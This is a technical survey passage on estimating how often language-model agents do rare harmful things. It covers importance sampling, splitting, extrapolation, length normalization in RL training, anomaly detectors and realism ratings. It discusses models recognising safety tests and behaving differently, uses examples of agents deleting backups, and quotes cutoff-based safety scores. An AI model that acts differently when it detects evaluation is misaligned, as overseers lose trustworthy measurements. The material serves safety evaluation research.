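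### Checking the weights

An evaluator without a reference value has to judge the estimate from the samples themselves. One simple check is to average the weights of all the samples, including those that don't show the behavior. If the proposal covers everything the original model can do, the weights should average 1, because Σ Q(y) × P(y)/Q(y) is the sum of all the original model's probabilities. An average far below 1 means the samples have missed a large part of what the original model does. But the check cannot detect a missing form of a rare behavior. In the backup example, missing every directory removal would lower the average by only 0.00008.

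Another common check is to estimate the variance from the samples and stop when it is small. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that this is unreliable because, for any chosen tolerance, the estimated variance will probably fall below it by some fixed number of samples, however badly the proposal fits. In their example, they sample 100 tosses of a fair coin and reweight them to represent a coin that lands heads 70 percent of the time. The estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small through a million samples and was a misleading guide to the actual error.

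They suggest checking the largest weight as a share of the total. If one sample out of 1,000 supplies a third of the total weight, the estimate depends on luck. A small share is necessary for a reliable estimate but not sufficient. In their counterexample, the proposal chooses evenly among many outcomes, while the original distribution puts about half its probability on one of them. Until that outcome is sampled, all the weights are equal and the estimate looks stable.

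Effective sample size, a widely used measure of how evenly the weight is spread, has the same weakness. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* uses it to guide training but warns that it cannot certify coverage, because it is unaffected by forms of the behavior that never appear in the samples.

Judging errors can also distort the estimate more than in plain sampling. In the backup example, a safe trajectory has a weight of about 2, and a real deletion under the balanced proposal has a weight of 0.0002. If the judge mislabels one safe trajectory in 1,000 samples as a deletion, the error adds 0.002 to the estimate, which is 20 times the true frequency. An evaluator should therefore read the flagged samples with the largest weights before trusting the result.

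### The effect of length

The weight of a trajectory is the product of the probability ratios for all its tokens, so small differences between the two models build up as the trajectory gets longer. Chatterjee and Diaconis give a formula for how many samples this requires. Let P_B be the original model's distribution restricted to trajectories that show the behavior, so that P_B(y) = P(y)h(y)/F. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of the proposal from this distribution is

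D = average of ln[P_B(y) / Q(y)] over trajectories drawn from P_B

If the logarithm doesn't vary too much around its average, an accurate estimate takes roughly e^D samples. With far fewer samples, the estimate will probably be wrong.

Even a small divergence per token makes the required number of samples very large when the output is long. The divergence is about 0.02 nats per token if, for example, the original model divides its probability evenly between two tokens and the proposal divides it 60 to 40. At that rate, a 300-token answer has a divergence of 6 nats and requires about 400 samples. A 1,000-token answer requires about 500 million samples, and a 5,000-token trajectory requires about 10⁴³.

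Plain sampling uses the original model as the proposal. The divergence D is then ln(1/F), so the required number of samples is about 1/F, regardless of trajectory length. Importance sampling therefore needs fewer samples only if its divergence is below ln(1/F). For a behavior that occurs once in 10,000 runs, ln(1/F) is about 9.2 nats, which a proposal that diverges by 0.02 nats per token reaches after 460 tokens. For a one-in-a-billion behavior, the same proposal reaches the limit after about 1,040 tokens, and many agent trajectories are longer than that.

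Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, replace the rough threshold with an exact condition. The weight of a trajectory drawn from P_B, divided by F, must almost always be much smaller than the number of samples. They also prove that a proposal whose divergence is far below ln(1/F) will be reliable whenever plain sampling is. However, their calculations suggest that plain sampling may converge faster when both methods work.

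Long trajectories don't necessarily have large divergences. The ideal proposal has a divergence of zero at any length. A very good one could match the original model on every routine token and differ only at the few decisions that lead to the behavior. Steering at every token makes many unnecessary changes.

### Switching back early

Angell and colleagues' switching technique avoids many of those changes. After the switch, the original model writes every token, so each remaining ratio is 1 and the weight stops changing. A 20-token opening followed by 5,000 tokens from the original model has the same weight as the opening alone.

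This works well if the opening largely determines the outcome. A chat model that begins by refusing usually keeps refusing, and one that begins by complying often completes a harmful answer. If it does so half the time, reaching the behavior after the switch takes only twice as many samples.

An agent may instead work normally for 4,000 tokens and then delete a backup in response to an error message. If the opening doesn't influence that decision, the deletion is as rare after the switch as before, and the proposal doesn't help. An evaluator who knew where the risky decision occurred could steer the model only there, but dangerous decisions may come at many points, some unexpected.

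### Splitting promising runs

An evaluator can also estimate the probability of a rare behavior by dividing it into a series of more likely stages. If a one-in-a-million behavior has six stages, each with a one-in-ten chance of following the one before, the evaluator can estimate each stage's probability from about 1,000 samples and multiply the results. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) does this with adaptive multilevel splitting, an algorithm that discards the lowest-scoring samples at each stage and makes varied copies of the rest. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) similarly breaks a small probability into larger ones, using intermediate events of increasing severity.

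Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, adapt a related method from molecular simulation. The original model generates all the text, so the method uses no proposal and no ratio of sequence probabilities. Suppose 100 unfinished answers each have a weight of 0.01, and two of them look likely to become harmful. The algorithm puts those two in one group, with a total weight of 0.02, and the other 98 in another, with a total weight of 0.98. It then draws 50 answers from each group with replacement and splits each group's weight equally among its draws. Each answer drawn from the first group has a weight of 0.0004, and each from the second has a weight of 0.0196.

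The model continues all 100 answers, and the algorithm repeats the process at later checkpoints. The final estimate is the total weight of the answers that turn out to be harmful. Liu and colleagues prove that this estimate is unbiased no matter how the algorithm forms the groups, because regrouping never changes a group's total weight. Poorly chosen groups make the estimate less precise, though.

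The main difficulty is recognizing which unfinished answers are likely to become harmful before any harmful text appears. Liu and colleagues first group answers by the model's internal representations and later switch to a harm score. They tested this on a 33-million-parameter story-writing model, using a prompt that led to a toxic story about once in 80,000 attempts. They repeated each estimate 40 times, using 14,336 samples each time. They compared their method with the importance sampling method of Angell and colleagues and a form of twisted sequential Monte Carlo, which Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) developed for language models in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*. Twisted sequential Monte Carlo steers unfinished answers toward outcomes that can be judged only from the complete text.

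| Method | Mean estimate (× 10⁻⁵) | Standard deviation (× 10⁻⁵) |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted ensemble, best version | 1.29 | 2.00 |
| Weighted ensemble, harm score only | 1.86 | 4.79 |
| Weighted ensemble, random groups | 2.14 | 7.00 |
| Importance sampling | 1.67 | 3.72 |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | 1.37 | 4.31 |
| Plain sampling (calculated) | 1.24 | 2.94 |

The best version was 2.16 times as efficient as plain sampling, and random grouping was 0.18 times as efficient. The last row follows from the reference frequency of 1.24 × 10⁻⁵ and the sample size. By that standard, both rival methods were less precise than plain sampling on this prompt, whereas Angell and colleagues found 10- to 20-fold savings on theirs. The reference value rests on about 13 toxic stories in a million, so it is too uncertain to show which method has the most accurate average.

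Liu and colleagues also tested their method on harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,024 samples per estimate. In the three categories they report in most detail, it came closer to the reference than either competing method. But two of these behaviors occurred in 2.6 and 3.8 percent of answers, and plain sampling would have been about as precise at those rates.

Weighted ensembles had their clearest advantage when the definition of harm changed. On another story prompt, the researchers lowered the score at which a story counted as toxic and reused the samples they had already drawn. The reference frequency under the broader definition was 2.89 × 10⁻⁴. The best weighted ensemble versions estimated 2.85 × 10⁻⁴, while the other two methods estimated 1.13 × 10⁻⁴ and 1.21 × 10⁻⁴. Proposals tuned to the old definition had produced too few of the stories that only the new definition counted as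 toxic. This matters in practice because safety evaluators often revise their definitions.

### Extrapolation

An evaluator can also measure something more common and extrapolate to the rare event. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares this approach with importance sampling. In its experiments, the randomness comes from the input rather than from sampling tokens, because the model always chooses its most probable token. The task was to estimate how often a random input would lead a small model, with one, two or four layers, to choose a particular token. The true probabilities ranged from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵, and each method could run the model about 65,000 times.

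Two of Wu and Hilton's methods used importance sampling to search for inputs that made the token more likely. The other two used extrapolation, fitting a probability distribution to the model's logits or internal activations and calculating how much of it lay in the region where the model would output the token. One extrapolation method split each activation into two uncorrelated parts and recombined parts from different inputs, which turned 65,000 samples into more than four billion artificial ones. Importance sampling tended to be more accurate than extrapolation, and both did better than plain sampling. Wu and Hilton still see value in extrapolation because it doesn't require finding an input that causes the behavior.

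A newer form of extrapolation uses a less safe version of the model under test, such as one from which researchers have removed the tendency to refuse. At each token, the evaluator combines the logits of the two models:

Combined logits = α × original logits + (1 − α) × less safe logits

An α of 1 gives the original model. The evaluator measures the behavior's frequency at lower values of α, where it is common, fits a straight line to the logarithms of those frequencies, and extends the line to an α of 1. If the frequency is 10 percent at an α of 0.6, 1 percent at 0.7 and 0.1 percent at 0.8, the estimate for the original model is 0.001 percent. This approach uses no importance weights, so it avoids their exponential growth with length.

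In a test with harmful requests to Qwen 3 4B, logit interpolation matched plain sampling with up to 30 times fewer runs. The test measured how well each method distinguished requests the model obeyed at least once in 100,000 runs from those it never obeyed. A method that does well on this test can rank requests by risk, but its estimated frequencies could still be much too high or too low.

The straight line is only an observed pattern, and it could fail if the two models misbehave in different ways. Suppose the original agent overwrites backups once in 100,000 runs and deletes the backup directory once in a million, while the less safe version only deletes the directory. The measured trend would mostly reflect directory deletions, so the prediction could miss overwriting, which is more common in the original agent.

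### Bounds instead of estimates

Nazeri and colleagues report a range for the frequency of harmful answers. The lower bound is the total probability of the harmful answers their search finds. The search favors branches that are probable and whose internal representations resemble those of harmful answers. If these criteria guide the search poorly, the lower bound may be far below the true frequency, but it is still valid.

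The search can stop as soon as a partial answer is harmful, because Nazeri and colleagues assume that nothing the model writes afterward can make it harmless. That assumption suits irreversible acts, such as deleting the only copy of a file, but works less well if a judge needs to see how a trajectory ends.

The upper bound comes from plain sampling and a standard confidence interval, so the search does not improve it. The experiments covered four prompts, with answers of at most 128 tokens, and allowed only 1,000 generated tokens per method in each setting. For one prompt to Phi-4 at a temperature of 1, the lower bound was 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ and the upper bound was 28 percent. That range is too wide to support a decision about deployment. Generating more answers would lower the upper bound, but only at the usual rate of about 3/n, where n is the number of answers sampled.

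### Applying these methods to agents

None of these tests involved an agent that used tools over several turns. To limit computation, Angell and colleagues tested only single answers from models that don't reason at length before responding, but they propose a formula for conversations in which a second model simulates the user. In this formula, the weight is the product of the ratios for all the tested model's turns.

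The same formula would apply to tool calls. The probability of a whole run is the probability of the model's tokens multiplied by the probability of the environment's replies. If the original model and the proposal face the same environment, the replies have the same probability under both given the same history, so they cancel in the weight. An evaluator can therefore run the proposal in a simulator without knowing how probable each error message or search result is. The estimate will still be wrong for deployment if the simulator produces these replies more or less often than real systems do.

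The length of runs is still the greatest obstacle to importance sampling for agents. Weighted ensemble sampling avoids that problem, and the end of each tool call would be a natural point to copy promising runs. But copying a run means copying the files, databases and other systems the agent has changed, which is easy in many simulated environments and much harder with live services. The evaluator would also need an early sign of trouble that works across many turns, and the internal signals that Liu and colleagues used have been tested only within single answers.

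Plain sampling already works for agent behaviors that are not especially rare. If an agent completes about 3,000 runs without deleting a database, we can be 95 percent confident that it does so less than once in 1,000 runs in the tested situation. Lowering that bound to one in a million would take about 3 million runs, or about 15 billion generated tokens if each run contains 5,000.

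## The case for length normalization and other substitutes

A likelihood cutoff and a frequency estimate both use the model's raw sequence probability. A third view holds that this number is a poor guide to plausibility, so an evaluator should correct or replace it first. Sequence probability falls for reasons unrelated to whether the behavior is strange. It falls with every token, which penalizes an agent for being thorough, and it falls when the agent has many equally good ways to word something.

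### Averaging over tokens

The simplest correction, length normalization, divides the log-likelihood by the number of tokens, n:

A(y) = (1/n) × Σ ln P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Raising *e* to the power of A(y) gives the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is easier to read. The reciprocal of this mean is perplexity, a standard measure of how well a language model predicts a text. If every token has a probability of 0.9, the geometric mean is 0.9 whether the output has 10 tokens or 10,000. The strange 20-token output from the earlier example scores 0.5, so it now ranks below the routine 1,000-token one, as most people would expect.

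Length normalization became common in machine translation in the 2010s. Translation systems searched for the most probable translation of a sentence, and because every extra word lowered the probability, they tended to favor translations that stopped too early. Developers divided the log-likelihood by the length, or by a power of it, to compare short and long candidates. They only needed to rank translations of the same sentence, and they could check whether the new ranking gave better translations. A safety evaluator, however, has to decide whether a single trajectory is realistic enough to count, and one step in it may matter more than all the others.

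Averaging handles that case badly. Take a 200-token run in which every token has a probability of 0.9, and replace one token with a destructive choice that has a probability of one in a million. If the other probabilities stay the same, the run becomes 900,000 times less probable, but the geometric mean falls only from 0.90 to 0.84. A harmless run in which every token has a probability of 0.84 would get the same score. The effect of the destructive token shrinks as the run gets longer:

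| Tokens in the run | Geometric mean without the destructive token | Geometric mean with it |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.900 | 0.453 |
| 200 | 0.900 | 0.840 |
| 2,000 | 0.900 | 0.894 |

An agent that copies out a long file before deleting it will therefore look more plausible than one that deletes it immediately.

Among runs of the same length, averaging changes the scale but not the ranking, and the new scale can make a loose cutoff look strict. A minimum geometric mean of 0.8 per token admits 200-token runs that are up to 17 billion times less probable than a run with probability 0.9 at every token. For 2,000-token runs, the factor is about 10¹⁰².

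The averages are also no longer probabilities, so an evaluator can't add them up to find how often a behavior occurs. They measure how predictable the wording is to the model, which may help spot garbled text. They don't measure how often an agent deletes a database or whether an administrator would find the deletion believable.

### Comparing sequences of the same length

A second correction compares a trajectory with the model's own samples of the same length:

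z(y) = (ℓ(y) − μₙ) / σₙ

Here ℓ(y) is the trajectory's log-likelihood, and μₙ and σₙ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-likelihoods of samples with n tokens. (The baseline Lₙ in Lin and colleagues' cutoff serves the same purpose but averages probabilities instead of their logarithms.) An evaluator could also report a percentile, such as "less probable than 99 percent of samples of this length."

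This score takes account of how much ordinary runs vary, which averaging ignores. Suppose that at every step a model gives a routine token a probability of 0.9, a harmless alternative almost all of the remaining 0.1, and a destructive token one in a million. A 200-token run contains about 20 of the alternatives on average. The log-likelihoods of such runs average −65 nats, with a standard deviation of 9.3. Replacing a routine token with the destructive one lowers the log-likelihood by 13.7 nats, or about 1.5 standard deviations. Roughly one harmless run in 15 falls at least that far below the average by chance, so a cutoff that excludes an average run with one destructive token would exclude those harmless runs too.

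The result also depends on the comparison group. A debugging session and a travel booking may both take 1,000 tokens but have little else in common. Comparing only runs from the same prompt avoids this problem, but may leave the evaluator with few samples of the right length.

### Typicality tests

Both of these scores treat a higher likelihood as more plausible. A typicality test also rejects sequences that are too probable. It compares a sequence's average surprise, the negative log-likelihood per token, with the model's entropy per token, H:

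|−ℓ(y)/n − H| ≤ δ

The evaluator chooses the tolerance δ. The same reasoning applies to the biased coin, whose most probable sequence of 100 tosses almost never occurs.

Entropy can drift as a text gets longer, so a single value of H may not suit a whole trajectory. The theorem of Mudireddy and colleagues suggests a better reference point, the entropy Hₜ of the distribution from which the model drew each token:

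D(y) = (1/n) × Σ [−ln P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) − Hₜ]

For the model's own samples, D averages zero at any fixed length. A value far below zero means the text is too predictable, perhaps because the model has memorized it, and a value far above zero means the text is too surprising.

The model with the destructive token has an entropy of about 0.325 nats at every step, so the two versions of the test agree. The table compares four of its possible 200-token runs:

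| Run | Sequence probability | Geometric mean | Average surprise compared with entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 routine tokens | 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.90 | 4.7 standard deviations below |
| 199 routine, 1 destructive | 8 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.84 | 3.2 standard deviations below |
| 180 routine, 20 alternatives | 6 × 10⁻²⁹ | 0.72 | Equal |
| 179 routine, 20 alternatives, 1 destructive | 6 × 10⁻³⁵ | 0.67 | 1.5 standard deviations above |

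The destructive run in the second row has about 13 trillion times the raw probability of the third run, which is ordinary. Averaging doesn't fix the order. A typicality test with a tolerance of two standard deviations does, but only because the second run has too few surprises. The destructive token brings that run closer to the entropy. The test also accepts the fourth run, which is just as destructive.

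This agent has a one-in-a-million chance of choosing a destructive token at each of 200 steps, so it chooses one in about one run in 5,000. None of the four columns shows that rate. A typicality test measures whether a text as a whole looks like a random sample from the model. It could help an evaluator recognize that a person or a search algorithm produced a trajectory the model would almost never write, but it doesn't measure how often the model behaves in a particular way.

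### A practical test in reinforcement learning

Training methods for language models have put length normalization to practical use. In reinforcement learning, a model answers a question several times, a program scores the answers, and an update makes the better answers more probable. Developers usually make several updates from each batch of answers, so the model has already changed by the time they use the later ones. Importance sampling can correct for the change by giving each answer the importance weight

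W = P_new(y | x) / P_old(y | x)

where P_old is the model that wrote the answer and P_new is the current one. As in rare-event estimation, this ratio can become extreme for long answers. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, therefore proposed GSPO, which replaces it with its nth root:

s = W^(1/n)

This is the geometric mean of the per-token ratios. Zheng and colleagues give two reasons for taking the root. It reduces variance, since a few tokens could otherwise change the ratio dramatically. It also puts short and long answers on the same scale. GSPO clips the ratio to limit the influence of answers whose ratio has moved too far from 1, and the shared scale lets it use one clipping range for answers of every length.

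"Group Sequence Policy Optimization" compares GSPO with GRPO, an earlier method that uses a separate ratio for each token, by using each to train a model based on Qwen3-30B-A3B. GSPO trained stably and performed better for the same amount of computation, even though the share of tokens it clipped was about 100 times as large. Alibaba's Qwen team later used GSPO for its Qwen3 models. However, the experiment didn't include the full ratio W, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from length normalization and how much from treating each answer as a unit.

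*Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) points out that taking the root biases the update, because the normalized ratio no longer exactly corrects for the difference between the two models. *ReSPO* (Chen, Ban and Hsieh, 2026) adds that the bias depends on length, because the exponent does.

For a constant change per token, the exact weight grows exponentially with the length of the answer, while GSPO's weight stays the same. The upper end of GSPO's clipping range in the Qwen3 experiment was 1.0004. If an answer has that ratio, the new model is about 4 percent more likely than the old model to write it when it is 100 tokens long, and about 55 times as likely when it is 10,000 tokens long. GSPO gives both answers a weight of 1.0004, although the exact weights are about 1.04 and 55.

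Taking the root also puts a factor of 1/n in the derivative of s, so each token in a long answer influences the update less than each token in a short one. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) argues that this favors brevity among correct answers, and that GSPO's clipping makes the imbalance worse by removing more of the incorrect answers. When a vision-language model was trained on one dataset, its answers became steadily shorter under GSPO but not under GRPO, though adding a set of harder mathematics problems made them grow under GSPO. Multiplying each answer's loss by its length removed the 1/n factor but kept the normalized ratio. This raised accuracy on a mathematics competition test by up to 6.9 percent compared with GSPO.

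Zhang, Ye and colleagues avoid the root by weighting each token by the product of the ratios up to and including that token. They prove that this gives an unbiased update with less variance than the full ratio, because it leaves out random variation from later tokens. On mathematics problems that the model solved with the help of Python code, their method had a better average score than GRPO and GSPO. However, the proof assumes that a token's estimated value depends only on the text so far, whereas in the experiments they used the score of the finished answer and clipped the ratios.

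Chen and colleagues keep the full ratio W but pass it through a smooth function that limits extreme weights. In all six settings they tested, their method scored higher late in training than every method with clipping. Length normalization is therefore not the only way to keep training stable.

### Why some researchers accept the bias

An unbiased weight is of little use if it varies so much that a few answers dominate every update. Suppose the logarithms of the token ratios vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.05. Over 10,000 tokens, the logarithm of W has a standard deviation of 5, so one standard deviation changes the weight by a factor of 148. The logarithm of s has a standard deviation of only 0.0005.

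Liu (2025) defends the root in *Rethinking GSPO* because it reduces variance. If token ratios are independent, averaging their logarithms divides the variance by the number of tokens. A single token that has become 100 times more probable adds 4.6 to the sum of the logarithms, which GSPO then divides by the length, so that token can't dominate the update. Liu tested the variance prediction by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on answers that averaged 817 tokens. The measured variance differed from the simple theory by a factor of 3.1, which Liu attributes to correlations between tokens and differences in length.

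The same argument helps explain GSPO's success with mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some parts of the network. Zheng and colleagues found that after a single update, about 10 percent of the parts their 48-layer model used for the same answer were different. Such changes can make individual token ratios jump even when the model's overall behavior is similar, and averaging smooths out the jumps. *Glasseek* (2026), which trains agents to do long searches, builds on GSPO and gives much the same reasons as Zheng and colleagues for normalizing the ratio.

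Liu also shows that s equals the old model's perplexity on the answer divided by the new model's. He takes this as a principled reason to take the root, since perplexity is a standard measure of language models. The identity is correct because it follows from the definitions, but it doesn't show that a change in perplexity is the right weight for an update.

The practical case for length normalization in training is stronger. Developers don't need the weight to be a true probability ratio, because they can judge the method by testing the finished model. In a safety estimate, however, the number is the result, so an error in it directly affects the decision about deployment. Averaging is useful in training because it limits the effect of a few extreme tokens, but for the same reason it hides a single destructive choice in a long agent run.

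### Detectors of anomalous trajectories

An evaluator can train a separate model to recognize abnormal trajectories instead of correcting the likelihood. In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) started from expert trajectories for 13 tasks, including mathematics, programming and web navigation. They altered one step in each trajectory and had a language model continue from there. The anomaly in each altered trajectory is that the agent makes an error that causes the task to fail, wastes steps, or carries on when it should have stopped. Together with the originals, these form a dataset of 63,484 trajectories, half of them normal. Human reviewers checked 500 and agreed with the type of anomaly in 96.2 percent of cases and its location in 94.5 percent.

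The researchers then trained a 4-billion-parameter model, TrajAD, on 90 percent of the data and tested it on the rest. The table compares TrajAD with the same model before this training. F1 combines precision, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall, the share of anomalies the detector finds.

| | Before training | TrajAD |
|---|---|---|
| Precision (%) | 79.1 | 82.9 |
| Recall (%) | 69.0 | 82.5 |
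| F1, averaged over both classes (%) | 70.4 | 81.8 |
| Correctly located and described the error (%) | 5.5 | 53.8 |

Some of this ability carried over to unfamiliar tasks. A version trained without tasks set in simulated physical environments had an F1 score of 83.1 percent on those tasks, compared with 83.8 percent for a version trained on them. The first version located errors less accurately, at 38.3 percent compared with 52.5 percent.

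The balanced test set makes the detector look more useful than it would be in practice. The detector's precision and recall imply that it flags about 17 percent of normal trajectories. If only one real trajectory in 1,000 were anomalous, about one alarm in 200 would be correct.

In *Trajectory Guard*, Advani (2026) trained a much smaller detector on 5,752 normal trajectories. The detector compares the agent's plan with the task. It also compresses the sequence of steps and tries to reconstruct it, on the assumption that it will reconstruct abnormal sequences poorly. Each check takes 32 milliseconds, at least 17 times faster than the language model judges it was compared with.

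Advani had GPT-5 insert one to three wrong steps into normal trajectories to create test cases. The detector's F1 scores were 0.88 and 0.94 on the two sources of trajectories. It also found 86 percent of 3,802 anomalous trajectories from a security benchmark and 92 percent of 184 failures in multi-agent systems. These two collections contained no normal trajectories, so they can't be used to measure how often the detector raises false alarms.

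Averaging also caused trouble for Advani, who first represented each trajectory by the average of numerical summaries of its steps. The normal steps diluted the abnormal ones, and F1 stayed below 0.70. The final detector, which processes the steps in order, worked better, but its F1 fell from 0.96 for trajectories of two to five steps to 0.87 for those with more than ten.

Both detectors measure how far a trajectory departs from examples of competent work. This is closest to the sense of "plausible" in which a behavior matches what others do in the same position. It has little to do with how often an agent does something, since the detectors would flag even its most common mistake each time. It also differs from safety. In one of the anomalies inserted into Advani's data, a telecom agent checks for scheduled tower maintenance, which is irrelevant to the customer's request but harmless.

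### Ratings of realism

A more direct approach is to ask a person or a model whether a transcript looks real. Researchers have mostly asked models, usually to improve safety tests, because a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. Many of these tests use Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic in which an auditor model plays the user and simulates the results of tool calls for the model under test.

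Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added a classifier that checks each of the auditor's actions and makes the auditor redo any that seem unrealistic. On Claude models, the classifier alone produced a median 37 percent reduction in signs that the tested model had recognized the test. The classifier was hard to calibrate because some strange features, such as giving the agent unusual authority, are needed to elicit the behavior under test. Anthropic says it sometimes flags too much or too little.

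A more basic problem with numerical ratings is that they can be coarse and wrong. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to rate transcripts from 0 (certainly a test) to 10 (certainly real). The ratings clustered around a few values, and the model sometimes confidently labeled real coding sessions as tests.

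Some researchers prefer the realism win rate. A judge model compares a test transcript with a real one and picks the more realistic of the two, and the win rate is the share of comparisons in which it picks the test transcript. In tests of whether an agent would cheat on a programming task, giving the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code raised the win rate from 4.6 to 32.8 percent. The real materials also improved the numerical ratings, and the tested model mentioned being tested less often.

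The judge also had a bias that matters for safety estimates. When Kissane and colleagues compared real transcripts with one another, Sonnet 4.5 rated conversations with harmful requests the least realistic, although real users had written them. Gemini 3 Pro showed less of this bias. An evaluator who used such a judge to exclude unrealistic trajectories might discard trajectories just because they were dangerous.

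Scores from different judges are hard to compare. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026), each model judged the realism of its own tests. In one experiment with ordinary Petri tests, the win rate was 66 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5, 12 percent for Sonnet 4.6 and 3 percent for Opus 4.7. The auditor and the scenarios were essentially the same, so much of the difference is probably because the more capable models are better at spotting tests.

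Ahlqvist and colleagues also used the tested model as a critic, having it suggest improvements to the auditor's actions and choose the most realistic version. This raised Sonnet 4.6's win rate from 10 to 26 percent. Since the same model also judged the final transcripts, part of the gain may reflect its own preferences. One version of the method asked the model whether a transcript came from a test or from real use, and took the probability of the answer "real use" as the score. This score reflects the model's judgment of the transcript rather than how often the model would write it, which is what sequence probability measures.

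Evidence that these scores match human judgment is thin. Ahlqvist and colleagues labeled 65 transcripts by hand to check the judge that detects when a model mentions being tested, but they say their realism win rates rely on unvalidated model judgments. Lim and Neo (2026) checked the scores differently in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, by scoring real transcripts too. They cut real coding sessions off partway and had an auditor continue them. The continuations had a win rate of 42 percent, compared with 43 percent for the original sessions and 29 percent for tests written from scratch. Because even real sessions scored only 43 percent, a score below 50 percent doesn't mean a transcript looks artificial. The comparison used only ten real sessions, and differences between those sessions accounted for 92 percent of the variation in the continuations'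 scores.

Realism ratings measure whether a situation looks believable to an informed observer, usually simulated by a model. They are a very poor guide to how often an agent does something. In Lim and Neo's tests, the average realism win rates for three scenarios differed by less than two percentage points, but the tested behavior occurred in 1 to 94 percent of runs, depending mainly on the scenario.

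## Whether a cutoff on single trajectories tracks frequency

Lin and colleagues describe their safety score as the probability that an agent stays safe in a given configuration. A developer would naturally take a score of 0.95 to mean that the agent behaves unsafely in about 5 percent of runs. That reading is justified only if the trajectories above the cutoff are representative of what the agent does. They may not be, because an agent can word one behavior in so many ways that no single wording is probable enough to reach the cutoff, and because most long trajectories can fall below it regardless of content. The calculations below are original and apply Lin and colleagues' definitions to invented agents.

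### One behavior in many wordings

Suppose a model receives a harmful request and all its possible responses have the same length. Half the time it gives the same stock refusal, word for word. Other safe responses make up 40 percent of its output, and harmful responses make up 10 percent. Each of these other responses is worded differently and has a probability of one in 10 million, so 4 million of them are safe and 1 million are harmful.

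As in the earlier disk-space example, the baseline Lₙ is a sum of squared probabilities:

Lₙ = 0.5² + 5,000,000 × (10⁻⁷)² ≈ 0.25

The 5 million variants make up half of the model's output but add only 0.00000005 to the baseline. With an ε of one in 10,000, the cutoff is 0.000025, which is 250 times the probability of any variant. Only the refusal passes the cutoff, so the safety score is 0.5 divided by 0.5, or 1. Yet the model gives a harmful response in one run out of ten, and 29 ordinary samples would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one harmful response.

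In the oracle study, Lin and colleagues suggest that a developer could prove that no jailbreak has a probability above one in a million and base a deployment decision on that proof. The invented model would pass this test, since its most probable harmful response has a probability of one in 10 million.

Lowering ε to four in 10 million would bring every variant into the budget at once, and the score would drop from 1 to the correct value of 0.9. But an evaluator can't choose the right ε without knowing how finely the model divides its probability among wordings.

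The error can also go in the other direction. The table compares the model above (A) with two others, using the same ε. Each scattered response has a probability of one in 10 million under A and B, and one in a billion under C.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal | 50% | 50% | None |
| Scattered safe responses | 40% | 49% | 99% |
| Harmful responses | 10%, scattered | 1%, one wording | 1%, one wording |
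| Total probability in budget | 50% | 51% | 1% |
| Safety score | 1 | 0.98 | 0 |

A has the best score, even though B and C are each ten times safer. C gets the worst possible score because its only predictable response is harmful.

Real models scatter their probability in this way, even over text they have memorized. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) measured how likely models were to reproduce the rest of a passage, exactly or nearly, when given its start. For one 50-token continuation from *The Great Gatsby*, Llama 1 13B had a 14.3 percent chance of producing the exact text. Versions within five token edits of it had a combined probability of at least 71.6 percent. Across the passages that Llama 2 7B had memorized from the novel, the exact text typically accounted for only 27.5 percent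 of the probability that the researchers found.

With the larger Llama 2 70B, 1,606 passages passed the study's threshold of one in 1,000 only when the researchers counted near-identical versions. For 1,289 of these, the exact text had a probability of zero under the decoder. The versions often differed from the exact text only in trivial ways, such as a space after a dash. Someone who checked only the exact wording would have concluded that the model could not reproduce those passages.

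Memorized text should vary less than most behavior, because the model has one particular wording to reproduce. An agent explaining why it is about to delete a directory has no such wording. Even at 1.2 effective choices per token, the lowest branching factor that Yang and colleagues highlight, a 50-token explanation has the equivalent of about 9,000 equally likely versions, and a 200-token explanation has about 7 quadrillion.

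One remedy is to ignore the parts of an output that don't matter. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* does something similar in some of its tests, measuring the probability of informative keywords because the probabilities of full outputs tend to be small. For an agent, an evaluator could add up the probabilities of all trajectories that issue the same destructive command and compare the total with a cutoff. That would solve the wording problem, but it requires estimating the behavior's total frequency, which makes the cutoff on single trajectories unnecessary.

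### Why most long runs fall below the cutoff

Length causes a separate problem, which would remain even if every behavior had only one wording. For outputs of a fixed length, Lₙ is the sum of the squared probabilities of all possible sequences:

Lₙ = Σ P(y)²

This is also the chance that two independent runs produce exactly the same n tokens. Squaring the probabilities gives the most probable sequences far more weight than their share of the model's actual output.

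Take a model that chooses between two tokens at every step, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, regardless of what came before. The chance that two runs match at one step is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, so Lₙ = 0.82ⁿ. The comparison between this baseline and an ordinary run depends on two kinds of entropy. The entropy used so far, also called Shannon entropy, is the average negative log-likelihood of a token:

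H = −Σ p ln p = 0.325 nats

Order-2 Rényi entropy, named after the mathematician Alfréd Rényi, instead takes the logarithm after averaging the probabilities:

H₂ = −ln Σ p² = −ln 0.82 = 0.198 nats

The log-likelihood of a run with n tokens averages −nH, while the logarithm of the cutoff is −nH₂ − ln(1/ε). The average run therefore falls below the cutoff when

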